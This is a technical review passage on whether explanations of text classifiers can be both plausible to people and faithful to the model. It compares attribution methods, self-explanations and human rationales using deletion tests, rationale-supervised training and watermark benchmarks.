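| Tasks | Sentence pairs, fact-checking, medical biographies | Sentiment, forced labour |
| Models | Fine-tuned on each task for the main result | Used without task training |
| Wrong answers | Included | Excluded |
| Words in self-explanations | Masked together, up to $k$ words | Masked in order of their effect on the model |
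| More faithful | Attributions | Self-explanations |

The order of masking probably favours self-explanations in Brandl and Eberle's test. Self-explanations and human rationales are unranked lists of words, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words greedily, by their effect on the model. Suppose a model gives "film" and "superb" as its reasons. The greedy order puts "superb" first if masking it has the larger effect, even if the self-explanation didn't indicate which word mattered more. An attribution method's order comes from its own scores, which may rank the words wrongly.

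This advantage can't explain everything, because Randl and colleagues masked equally ranked words in random order and still found self-explanations no less faithful than those from the gradient and attention methods.

Fayyaz and colleagues' procedure has the opposite bias. When a self-explanation contained fewer than $k$ words, or words that were not in the text, the researchers masked fewer words than they did for attribution methods, which always supply enough. This may be why masking the words in the fine-tuned Mistral's self-explanations flipped only 16.33% of e-SNLI predictions, while masking random words flipped 27.00%. Even a poor method of choosing words should flip about as many predictions as random choice if both mask the same number of words.

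The prompts may also matter. For e-SNLI, Fayyaz and colleagues supplied the label and asked which words were most relevant to the relationship between the two sentences. This question is about the text, so a model could answer it well even if it had no access to how it had chosen a label. Brandl and Eberle asked for explanations of the model's own output. Randl and colleagues continued the conversation in which the model had classified the text and asked which phrase had influenced its assessment.

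Wrong answers are a less convincing explanation. Excluding them should help self-explanations if they imitate people, because it removes many cases in which the model relied on words that people would not choose. But high accuracy is not enough to make self-explanations more faithful than attribution methods. In Fayyaz and colleagues' results on MedicalBios before fine-tuning, the models were right at least 83% of the time, yet prompting beat every attribution method for Llama-3 and lost to all of them for Mistral and Llama-2.

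The choice of attribution method could explain some of the remaining difference. The 2024 version of Brandl and Eberle's study used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the answer's score back through the network one layer at a time, while Fayyaz and colleagues used gradients and attention. The tasks also differ. Sentiment often depends on a few obvious words, which a model can name by imitating people, but in e-SNLI the model has to pick out the words that relate two sentences.

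A comparison that could settle the question would mask the same number of words for every method, order them by the same rule, and explain the label that the model predicted. It would also have to mask words in the same way, since deletion scores depend on whether words are removed or replaced, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* points out. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison by using matched deletion tests on transcripts of school lessons, but it compares sentence rankings written by large language models with SHAP attributions for other models.

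The answer matters for attempts to train better self-explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, used an attribution method to find the most influential word in each input and trained the model to name that word. If attributions land on structural tokens, as Brandl and Eberle found, this kind of training needs to filter them out, or it could make self-explanations less plausible without making them more informative.

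### Four attribution methods on a small decision model

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) scored attributions for decision models, a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Skipping text generation makes attribution methods that need hundreds of runs per input practical. The most detailed comparison used Tev1-0.8B (0.8 billion parameters) on 60 e-SNLI pairs and 40 invented notes about emergency patients.

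The audit covers LIME, KernelSHAP, S1-SHAP and leave-one-out, which is occlusion by deleting the word. S1-SHAP is KernelSHAP applied to the log-odds of the answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead of its probability $p$. When a model is nearly certain, small changes in probability produce large changes in log-odds. For example, when the probability falls from 0.989 to 0.943, the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8.

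Plausibility here is the share of the $g$ top-ranked words that fall inside the marked text, where $g$ is the number of marked words. In e-SNLI, the marked words are those that at least two of three annotators highlighted. In the patient notes, they are the symptoms and signs that Delaunay had inserted to determine the correct answer. The scores below are for questions with three possible answers.

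| Data | Method | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.591 | 0.277 |
| | LIME | 0.575 | 0.663 | 0.289 |
| | KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.658 | 0.260 |
| | S1-SHAP | 0.565 | 0.664 | 0.287 |
| | Random | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.528 |
| Patient notes | Leave-one-out | 0.551 | 0.433 | 0.059 |
| | LIME | 0.500 | 0.464 | −0.022 |
| | KernelSHAP | 0.483 | 0.453 | −0.065 |
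| | S1-SHAP | 0.482 | 0.446 | −0.053 |
| | Random | 0.325 | 0.056 | 0.393 |

Leave-one-out has the highest plausibility and the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods on both datasets. The same is true when the model answers a yes/no question about each input. In these four settings, the rank correlation across the methods ranges from −0.2 to −0.8 between plausibility and comprehensiveness, and from −0.2 to −1 between plausibility and sufficiency. These coefficients are also calculated from the published scores.

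Both scores clearly separate the four methods from random rankings. If the random ranking counts as a fifth method, all four correlations with comprehensiveness become positive, between 0.1 and 0.4. The scores therefore disagree about methods that all work to some degree, and some of the differences between these methods are tiny. On e-SNLI, the plausibility scores of leave-one-out and KernelSHAP differ by only 0.026. Delaunay also calculated plausibility only for inputs that the model classified correctly, but calculated deletion scores for all 100 inputs.

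No method can beat leave-one-out when the test removes a single word. It falls behind when the test removes several, because, like any form of occlusion, it misses words that have a substitute elsewhere in the text. Delaunay illustrates this with a note about a stroke patient that mentions "sudden facial droop and slurred speech". A larger model gave the case a 98.7% probability of being urgent, and deleting any single word changed that probability by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out therefore ranked "glasses" and "arrived" among the top five words. KernelSHAP put "slurred", "sudden" and "droop" in its top five, though "ambulance" came second.

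Delaunay confirmed the weakness in a test with a known answer, which gave six decision models a rule that either of two code words triggers an answer, and used notes containing both. Leave-one-out placed only 64% of the code words at the top of its rankings, while KernelSHAP and S1-SHAP placed at least 97% there. With a single code word, every method found it at least 95% of the time.

Delaunay repeated the deletion test, replacing words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them, and leave-one-out still had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four methods in every setting. However, the gap between good and random rankings narrowed. On e-SNLI, S1-SHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.664 to 0.598, while that of the random ranking rose from 0.195 to 0.297. Mask symbols appear to disturb the model even when they replace unimportant words.

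The audit also offers some evidence on the plausibility of self-explanations. On the patient notes, 56.8% of the top-ranked words in attributions for Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary language model, fell inside the planted symptoms and signs, compared with 45.4% of the words the model named itself. Delaunay did not run the named words through the deletion tests, so these figures do not show which words were more faithful.

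The correlation between the two scores is negative across methods but positive across models. Across the six decision models, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness and the plausibility score on the patient notes have a rank correlation of 0.71. The larger models tended to rely more on the planted symptoms, and deleting their top-ranked words often had a larger effect.

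## Human rationales put through the deletion tests

When plausibility and faithfulness scores conflict, the attribution methods may be at fault, or the model may rely on different words from the ones people mark. Researchers can check the second possibility without running any attribution method, by deleting the words people marked. If the human rationales score badly, a method that matched them perfectly would too.

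### The argument and its assumptions

The argument has four steps:

1. A perfectly plausible method selects exactly the words that people marked, so $A = H$ on every input.
2. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the model, the text and the selected words. It makes no difference how anyone chose those words.
3. The method therefore gets the same deletion scores as the human rationales.
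4. If another selection of the same length scores better, a method can reach that score only by replacing some marked words with unmarked ones, which lowers its plausibility.

Step 1 treats an attribution as a set of words, but most methods produce a ranking. A ranking gets an average precision of 1 if the marked words come before all others, in any order. AOPC also depends on the order of the marked words, so two rankings with an average precision of 1 can get different AOPC scores.

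Step 4 holds only if some other selection scores better than the human rationales. If a model's output barely changes under any deletion, every selection has low comprehensiveness, and a low score for the human rationales does not indicate a conflict. The argument also assumes that deletion scores reflect what the model relied on rather than how it responds to out-of-distribution inputs. Finally, the argument applies only to perfect plausibility. Among methods that match people moderately well, the more plausible ones could still be more faithful.

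Human rationales do not always score badly. Brandl and Eberle found that masking them affected large language models more than masking the top words from attribution methods. In Lu and Ma's study, GPT-4's rationales had higher comprehensiveness than both gradient methods.

### Six datasets and four models

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) ran the deletion tests on human rationales from six datasets, four of which are also in ERASER.

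| Dataset | Task | Average length (words) | Share of words marked | Should the marks cover all the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | Does a Wikipedia editor's comment contain a personal attack? | 52 | 19.1% | Yes |
| SST | Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? | 19 | 34.6% | Yes |
| Film reviews | Is a full review positive or negative? | 774 | 11.3% | No |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 322 | 22.9% | Yes |
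| FEVER | Does a source text support or refute a claim? | 321 | 24.0% | No |
| e-SNLI | How are two sentences related? | 21 | 25.2% | Yes |

The SST rationales are less direct than the others because an algorithm derived the marked words from people's sentiment ratings of every phrase.

Carton and colleagues reversed the sufficiency score so that higher is better, and counted any rise in probability as zero. With $r$ as the marked words,

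$$\text{Suff}(r) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(r)_j\bigr), \qquad \text{Comp}(r) = \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(x\setminus r)_j\bigr)$$

A sufficiency of 0.77 on this scale means that the probability of the predicted class drops by 0.23 on average when only the marked words remain.

The tests used logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), an LSTM and RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, the most accurate model, the human rationales had a comprehensiveness between 0.3 and 0.5. It was highest on e-SNLI and second highest on the film reviews, although annotators didn't have to mark all the evidence in those reviews. Comprehensiveness was far lower with logistic regression and random forests.

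Sufficiency showed the opposite pattern. On five of the six datasets, the human rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests. A weak model can score high on sufficiency because it is never confident. On SST, logistic regression often gave its predicted class a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so that probability could not fall far when the model saw only the rationale.

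Carton and colleagues compared the human rationales with an empty text, but not with other selections of the same length. Their results show that human rationales fall short of perfect deletion scores, but not how much better an attribution method could score.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, also found large differences between models. They fine-tuned four Transformers of similar size on six datasets and measured how the probability of the correct label changed when they deleted everything except the human rationale. The probability generally fell for BERT but tended to rise for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. The models were more often correct on the inputs where the probability fell most. This is partly arithmetic, because the probability of the correct label cannot fall far if it starts low.

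### Differences between classes

For RoBERTa, the sufficiency of the human rationales was similar across the classes of most datasets, but their comprehensiveness was not. On FEVER, deleting the marked evidence had a larger effect when the model predicted "refutes" than when it predicted "supports". The effect was also larger for negative film reviews than for positive ones, and for false answers in MultiRC than for true ones.

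The gap was widest on WikiAttack. Annotators highlighted personal attacks, so they marked 35% of the words in comments that contained an attack and less than 5% in the rest. The harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." has an empty human rationale, which scores 0.971 on sufficiency and 0 on comprehensiveness.

Keeping only the words of an empty rationale leaves an empty text, for which the model predicts "no attack". The prediction stays the same, so the empty rationale counts as almost perfectly sufficient. Deleting the words of an empty rationale leaves the text unchanged, so its comprehensiveness is zero for any model.

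Nobody can highlight the evidence for "no attack", because that evidence is the absence of an attack. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) covers only positive predictions of hate speech for a similar reason: it is hard to say why "I would like some coffee" is not hateful. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) takes a similar approach. Its method searches for minimal sets of words that are enough on their own for the model's decision, and returns nothing if the model would make the same decision about an average input.

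### Correcting for the empty text

Carton and colleagues corrected both scores using the null difference $D$, which is the drop in probability when the model receives an empty text $\varnothing$:

$$D = \max\bigl(0,\; m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j\bigr)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}(r) = \frac{\text{Suff}(r) - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)}{1 - \text{Suff}(\varnothing)} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{Suff}(r)}{D}, \qquad \text{NormComp}(r) = \frac{\text{Comp}(r)}{D}$$

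They limited both results to between 0 and 1. An empty rationale now has a normalized sufficiency of 0, and deleting the whole text gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 1. For the harmless comment, $D$ is 1 − 0.971 = 0.029. The drop from keeping only the empty rationale is also 0.029, so its normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.029/0.029 = 0.

With this correction, the difference in comprehensiveness between the two FEVER classes mostly disappeared, which suggests that it came from the model's default bias toward one answer. The differences on the film reviews and MultiRC remained.

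The correction can mislead when $D$ is small. If the probability is 0.60 for the full text and 0.50 for an empty input, $D$ is 0.10, and a drop of only 0.08 gives a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.8. This is why logistic regression, with its low confidence, got very high normalized scores on SST.

The correction matters most for comparing models, classes or datasets. For a single input, $D$ is the same for every attribution method, so the correction doesn't change the order of the methods unless the limits of 0 and 1 create ties. It can change the order of their average scores across inputs, because inputs with a small $D$ gain weight.

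Even normalized scores depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of the human rationales kept fluctuating.

### Retraining on the marked words

A human rationale may score low on sufficiency because the marked words lack information or because a model trained on full texts handles fragments badly. To distinguish these causes, Carton and colleagues measured RoBERTa's accuracy in three conditions: trained and tested on full texts, trained on full texts but tested on only the marked words, and trained and tested on only the marked words.

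Sufficiency was a poor predictor of accuracy. MultiRC and SST had almost the same sufficiency, about 0.85, but testing on the marked words alone raised accuracy on MultiRC and lowered it on SST. On e-SNLI (sufficiency 0.77), accuracy fell sharply when a model trained on full texts was tested on the marked words alone. Training on the marked words raised accuracy above its full-text level.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, published exact figures for a BERT model trained on full texts:

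| Dataset | Accuracy on full text (%) | Accuracy on marked words only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 |

When Carton, Kanoria and Tan also trained BERT on the marked words, its accuracy on e-SNLI rationales rose to nearly 100%, probably because the marking rules differed by label, so the marks reveal the label. They therefore expect the original model to underestimate how informative human rationales are, and the retrained model to overestimate it.

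Retraining also produces a different model, so the new model's accuracy shows whether the marked words contain enough information to predict the label, not whether the original model used them.

### Fidelity curves

A selection can score well just by being long. The whole text has perfect sufficiency and a normalized comprehensiveness of 1, but it is useless as an explanation. Carton and colleagues therefore drew fidelity curves, which show how the two normalized scores fall as a rationale shrinks. They removed a random 5% of the marked words from the rationale, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and averaged the scores over several random draws at each step.

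A word that leaves the rationale goes back into the rest of the text. If it is enough for the prediction on its own, comprehensiveness falls quickly. If it works only together with other marked words, comprehensiveness hardly changes until those words go back too. The two curves together indicate what kind of words people marked:

| Marked words | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Datasets with this pattern |
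|---|---|---|---|
| Brief: few words to spare | Falls fast | Falls fast | FEVER |
| Redundant: several words make the same point | Falls slowly | Falls fast | WikiAttack, SST, film reviews |
| Irrelevant: many words contribute nothing | Falls slowly | Falls slowly | None |
| Dependent: words work only in combination | Falls fast | Falls slowly | e-SNLI, mostly also MultiRC |

Carton and colleagues attribute the FEVER pattern to irrelevant words, but by their own key, two fast drops indicate brevity. They also give no numerical cut-off between fast and slow drops. The clearest result is that human rationales are redundant where the model classifies a single text, but dependent in two of the three tasks where it must relate a text to a question or claim.

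### Why human rationales score badly

Carter and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict beer aroma ratings from reviews in which annotators had marked the relevant sentences. Those sentences alone often failed to preserve the model's decision, because the model had relied on other parts of the review. When they did preserve it, the minimal sets of words that Carter and colleagues found tended to lie within them (correlation of 0.49).

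Sometimes a model uses the marked words but also needs others. In one e-SNLI pair, a man "sits on a couch" in one sentence and "is laying down on the couch" in the other, and people marked "sits" and "laying". The prediction collapsed both when these words were deleted (comprehensiveness 0.999) and when only they were kept (sufficiency 0.002). Carton and colleagues think the model had not learned that sitting rules out lying down. It may also have struggled with an input of two isolated words.

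**The annotators marked too little or too much.** One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. Annotators marked the sentence with the release date but not the album's title, and the rationale's sufficiency was 0.005. Marking too much does less damage. When Carton, Kanoria and Tan altered the MultiRC rationales, adding unmarked words reduced BERT's accuracy much less than removing the same number of marked ones.

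Kamp and colleagues compared two ways of combining several annotators' marks on HateXplain. Keeping every word that any annotator marked gave better sufficiency on all four models than keeping only the words that all of them marked. Some of this advantage may come from length, since the larger selection keeps more of the text.

A text can contain several sufficient reasons for a prediction. One WikiAttack comment insults another editor twice, but people marked only one of the insults. The model makes the same prediction from that insult alone (sufficiency 1.0) and from the rest of the comment without it (comprehensiveness 0.001). Carter and colleagues found a beer review with three separate sets of words, each enough for the model to predict a good aroma.

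### Redundancy in numbers

Redundancy lowers comprehensiveness even when the model uses the marked word. For example, an invented classifier starts from log-odds of 0, adds 3 each for "superb" and "wonderful", and ignores all other words. The probability it gives that a review is positive is 0.500 with neither word, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both.

| Words in the review | Words marked | Probability, full text | Probability without marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
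|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | superb | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.453 | 1 |
| superb, wonderful | superb | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| superb, wonderful | superb, wonderful | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 1 |

"Superb" adds 3 to the log-odds in every row. But when the review also contains "wonderful", marking only "superb" gives a tenth of the comprehensiveness it gives without "wonderful". Correcting for an empty text does not help, because $D$ is 0.498, which leaves the normalized score at only 0.09.

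Measuring the drop in log-odds would solve the problem for this classifier, since deleting "superb" lowers the log-odds by 3 in both reviews. It would not help if either word alone were enough to produce the full score, as either input is in a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

Redundancy can also make plausibility and faithfulness conflict when people and the model agree about which words matter. If an annotator marks only "superb", a method that selects both words has a precision of 0.5 but eleven times the comprehensiveness of a method that selects "superb" alone.

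The tests on human rationales involve no attribution method, so the low scores cannot be due to a flaw in one. If a model relies on words that people do not mark, switching to another method will not change that. Researchers can look for this mismatch by scoring the human rationales alongside the attribution methods, using the same number of words for each. If a method scores higher than the human rationales on the deletion tests, making it match them exactly would lower its faithfulness score. If the human rationales score higher, the method has missed words whose deletion affects the prediction more than deleting the words it chose.

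## Experiments that change what the model relies on

Comparing existing classifiers can show that plausibility and faithfulness scores differ, but not whether raising one would change the other. To test this, some researchers have trained models on human rationales and then measured both scores. Others add an artificial cue, such as a watermark, to the data so that they know what an accurate model must be using. In these experiments, training that made explanations more plausible had no consistent effect on faithfulness, and changing what the model relied on did not reliably make its explanations more plausible.

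### A loss for plausibility and a loss for faithfulness

Most studies add a term for the human rationales to the usual training loss, which measures classification errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the human rationales count in training. The studies differ in what they compare with these rationales. If they compare attention weights, a gradient map or the output of a separate network, training acts on the explanation, and the loss can fall even if the classifier keeps relying on the same words. Researchers can instead train the classifier to predict the label from only the words marked in the rationales, so that training acts on its predictions.

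Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, trained for accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness at once. One version has two networks, a classifier and an extractor that scores the words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha_p\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}} + \alpha_c\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \alpha_s\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}$$

The plausibility term is the extractor's error in predicting which words people marked. For the comprehensiveness term, let $\text{CE}(x)$ be the classifier's error on the full text and $\text{CE}(x\setminus r)$ its error without the top-ranked words $r$:

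$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = \max\bigl(-m,\; \text{CE}(x) - \text{CE}(x\setminus r)\bigr) + m$$

This term falls as deleting $r$ increases the classifier's error, until the increase reaches the margin $m$. The sufficiency term falls as the classifier's error on $r$ alone falls. The plausibility term updates only the extractor and the faithfulness terms update only the classifier, so the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor highlights.

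The table compares plain gradients on an ordinary classifier with two extractors, one trained only for plausibility and one trained alongside a classifier with the faithfulness terms. The task score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E, and F1 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Explanation | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Gradients | 0.589 | 0.142 | 0.256 | 93.8 |
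| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.844 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9 |
| | Extractor, both | 0.858 | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8 |
| Movie Reviews | Gradients | 0.133 | 0.184 | 0.107 | 95.3 |
| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.943 | 0.024 | 0.238 | 95.8 |
| | Extractor, both | 0.937 | 0.283 | 0.216 | 94.3 |
| CoS-E | Gradients | 0.373 | 0.331 | 0.352 | 63.6 |
| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.761 | 0.180 | 0.390 | 64.1 |
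| | Extractor, both | 0.764 | 0.293 | 0.321 | 62.5 |
| MultiRC | Gradients | 0.223 | 0.222 | 0.120 | 69.8 |
| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.718 | 0.127 | 0.322 | 69.9 |
| | Extractor, both | 0.719 | 0.135 | 0.165 | 67.5 |
| e-SNLI | Gradients | 0.598 | 0.313 | 0.380 | 90.8 |
| | Extractor, plausibility only | 0.879 | 0.311 | 0.371 | 90.8 |
| | Extractor, both | 0.870 | 0.335 | 0.346 | 90.5 |

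The plausibility-only extractor learns only from annotators, so it would highlight the same words whatever the classifier relied on. On Movie Reviews it matches people almost perfectly, but deleting its top-ranked words hardly affects the classifier's prediction. On SST and e-SNLI it does about as well as gradients on both faithfulness scores, presumably because those classifiers rely more on the words people mark.

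Adding the faithfulness terms raises comprehensiveness on all five datasets, though only slightly on MultiRC, and changes AUPRC by less than 0.02. Task performance falls by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The Movie Reviews result is unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.217 over three runs. Both scores can therefore be high at once, but here that happened because training made the classifier rely more on the text the explanation highlights.

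Raising faithfulness alone did little to improve plausibility. Chan and colleagues also applied the faithfulness terms, without human rationales, to a classifier explained by integrated gradients. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.134 to 0.505 on Movie Reviews and from 0.162 to 0.505 on MultiRC, but AUPRC changed by less than 0.003 on both. AUPRC rose noticeably only on CoS-E, from 0.401 to 0.470.

In another test on SST, a classifier was trained to depend on highlighted words fixed in advance. Comprehensiveness was 0.232 with the words people had marked and 0.242 with the words they had left unmarked. Accuracy was 93.8% and 93.5% respectively. A developer could therefore train a classifier so that a senseless explanation gets a good comprehensiveness score. But sufficiency, where lower is better, favoured the human marks (0.249 against 0.357), probably because the unmarked words say little about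 a sentence's sentiment.

Chan and colleagues rank methods by the average of their normalized scores for faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. On Movie Reviews, the plausibility-only extractor averages 0.667, higher than any of the existing methods they compared it with, even though its comprehensiveness is only 0.024. A method can therefore rank well because of its high plausibility score even when its explanations have almost nothing to do with the model's predictions.

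A user study exposed a different problem with AUPRC. One model that selects words and then classifies had an AUPRC of 0.856 on SST, but annotators who saw its highlights guessed its prediction correctly only 41% of the time. Chan and colleagues explain that the model often predicted the wrong label even though its highlights resembled the human reasons for the correct one. The study used only 50 sentences, and its five annotators agreed weakly with one another.

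*Learning to Explain* (2026) also trains an explainer on human rationales, using the classifier's attention patterns as input. It argues that plausibility is the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, because deletion creates out-of-distribution inputs and the true explanation is unknown. Deletion tests do have these weaknesses, but the extractor on Movie Reviews got an AUPRC of 0.943 without any information about the classifier, so a high plausibility score cannot show that an explanation describes the model.

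### Training the classifier on the marked words

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, left the attribution method alone and trained the classifier on the marked words. For each text, their rationale loss compares the human rationale $h$ with random selections of words from the same text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}} = -\ln\frac{e^{g(h)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g(h_j)}}$$

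Here $g$ is the classifier's score for the correct class, and the sum covers $h$ and, in the main tests, two random selections. The loss is low when the classifier responds more strongly to the marked words than to random ones. The full loss is $w_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + w_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}$, where the weights add up to 1.

The researchers used an optimizer to find about 30 settings of the weights that trace the trade-off between the two losses. They looked for Pareto-optimal models, which no other model beats on one goal without doing worse on the other. They then picked one model by eye for each combination of dataset and classifier. The table shows how each differs from a model trained on labels alone, with LIME as the attribution method. Accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points. Higher is better in every column, because the researchers reversed the sign of sufficiency.

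| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| | Word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movie Reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| | Word counts | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
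| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| | Word counts | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Plausibility rose in all nine cases, but by less than 1.5 points in seven of them. About half of the relevant HateXplain explanations already had a perfect AUPRC, and excluding them raises DistilBERT's gain from 1.1 to 3.3 points. Logistic regression on weighted word counts, the simplest model, gained the most plausibility but lost more than nine points of accuracy.

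Resck and colleagues conclude that the method keeps explanations faithful. Sufficiency improved in seven cases and never got worse, but comprehensiveness fell in six. Sufficiency may have improved partly because the classifier had trained on isolated marked words, and the sufficiency test also gives it fragments of text. The researchers also chose the nine models from plots of test results, which probably makes the gains look larger than they would be on new data.

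Resck and colleagues' method avoids one ethical objection. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in a later paper that developers should not pursue plausibility, because an explainer designed to convince people may justify decisions falsely. Resck and colleagues reply that they change only the model's decisions, never the explainer. However, they trained only the final layer in their experiments on language models, and they acknowledge that removing a model's shortcuts would require updating most or all of its weights.

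### Accuracy gains depend on the task

Training on human rationales does not reliably make classifiers more accurate. Kamp and colleagues trained the last attention layer of four models to match human rationales on 14 versions of their tasks. On average over three runs, F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. The clearest benefit was for BERT on recognising arguments, where F1 rose by 14% on new topics but by only 1% on topics it had trained on. The sufficiency of the human rationales did not reliably predict which tasks would benefit.

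Extra training data can sometimes raise plausibility as much as human rationales do. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) added experts' rationales to the training data of a medical classifier and measured how well its attention covered the words experts had marked in 2,446 test documents. Adding ordinary reports instead gave statistically similar plausibility. Without this comparison, researchers could attribute to the rationales an improvement that extra text alone would have produced.

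### Supervised attention in media-bias models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, used rationale training to vary plausibility and see whether faithfulness followed. Their balanced dataset contains 2,762 news sentences. In the biased ones, experts marked the words responsible, an average of 1.7 per sentence. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa with and without this loss:

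$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar a_i - r_i)^2$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the last layer's attention to token $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $r_i$ is 1 for a marked token and 0 otherwise. The loss directly rewards plausible attention, so a rise in attention's plausibility would be expected and would not show that the model had changed what it relies on.

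To test faithfulness, the researchers masked the marked words, then restored the original outputs of the attention heads (the parallel units in each attention layer) that most influenced the prediction. Biased and unbiased sentences originally differed in predicted bias, and retention is the share of that difference that the restored heads recover. The table gives plausibility as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and retention for 30 heads.

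| Model | Training | Attention AUROC | Gradient×attention AUROC | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Labels only | 0.523 | 0.583 | 0.565 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.476 | 0.566 | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | Labels only | 0.554 | 0.621 | 0.921 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.487 | 0.535 | 0.414 |
| RoBERTa-base | Labels only | 0.492 | 0.687 | 0.287 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.575 | 0.674 | 0.487 |
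| RoBERTa-large | Labels only | 0.470 | 0.620 | 0.071 |
| | Supervised attention | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.032 |

Supervision made attention more plausible on the test data in both RoBERTa models but less plausible in both BERT models, so even the expected gain in plausibility did not reliably carry over to new sentences. Chen and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.5$ because it improved accuracy and plausibility for BERT-base on a validation set, but both got worse on the test set.

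Retention did not consistently rise with plausibility. Attention became more plausible in both RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large, but retention rose in the base model and fell slightly in the large one. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between retention and the AUROC of gradient×attention, which was always the most plausible of the three methods tested, is −0.31. This correlation, calculated from the published scores, is not significant, because with eight models it would have to be beyond about ±0.74.

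BERT-large has the highest retention score, 0.921, but its original difference in probability between biased and unbiased sentences was only 0.016, so the heads recovered most of a very small difference. The researchers took these probabilities from a separate linear classifier that they trained on the model's internal vectors. More importantly, retention measures how much of the prediction a few heads can reproduce, not whether the highlighted words affected it. If a model spreads its computation over hundreds of heads, retention could be low even when an attribution identifies exactly the right words.

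### Building a dataset with a known answer

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this uncertainty by forcing models to use a feature they had added. For example, with photographs of two similar bird species, the procedure is:

1. Toss a coin for each photograph to decide whether to keep its label or swap it. The birds now carry no information about the label.
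2. Add a watermark to every photograph with a positive new label.
3. Train a classifier and keep it only if its accuracy is high.
4. Measure how much of the attribution falls on the watermark area.

More generally, if each label survives with probability $r$, a model that ignores the watermark can expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. Any model that does clearly better must be using the watermark. The score is the share of attribution in the region $F$ that the change affects:

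$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

With random labels, this should be close to 1. For photographs without a watermark, $F$ is the area where the watermark would have been, because the model can use its absence as evidence for the negative class.

The researchers trained 100 image classifiers using five kinds of image alteration, including blurring and brightness changes, and 70 of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, placing 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. The methods were better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although people need the most help with the faint ones.

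If the original labels remain partly informative, the added feature's correct share of the credit is a range. Under Shapley values, a perfect classifier should give that feature at least $1.5 - r$ of the credit, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's attributions to watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its attributions to the other kinds of change showed no such trend.

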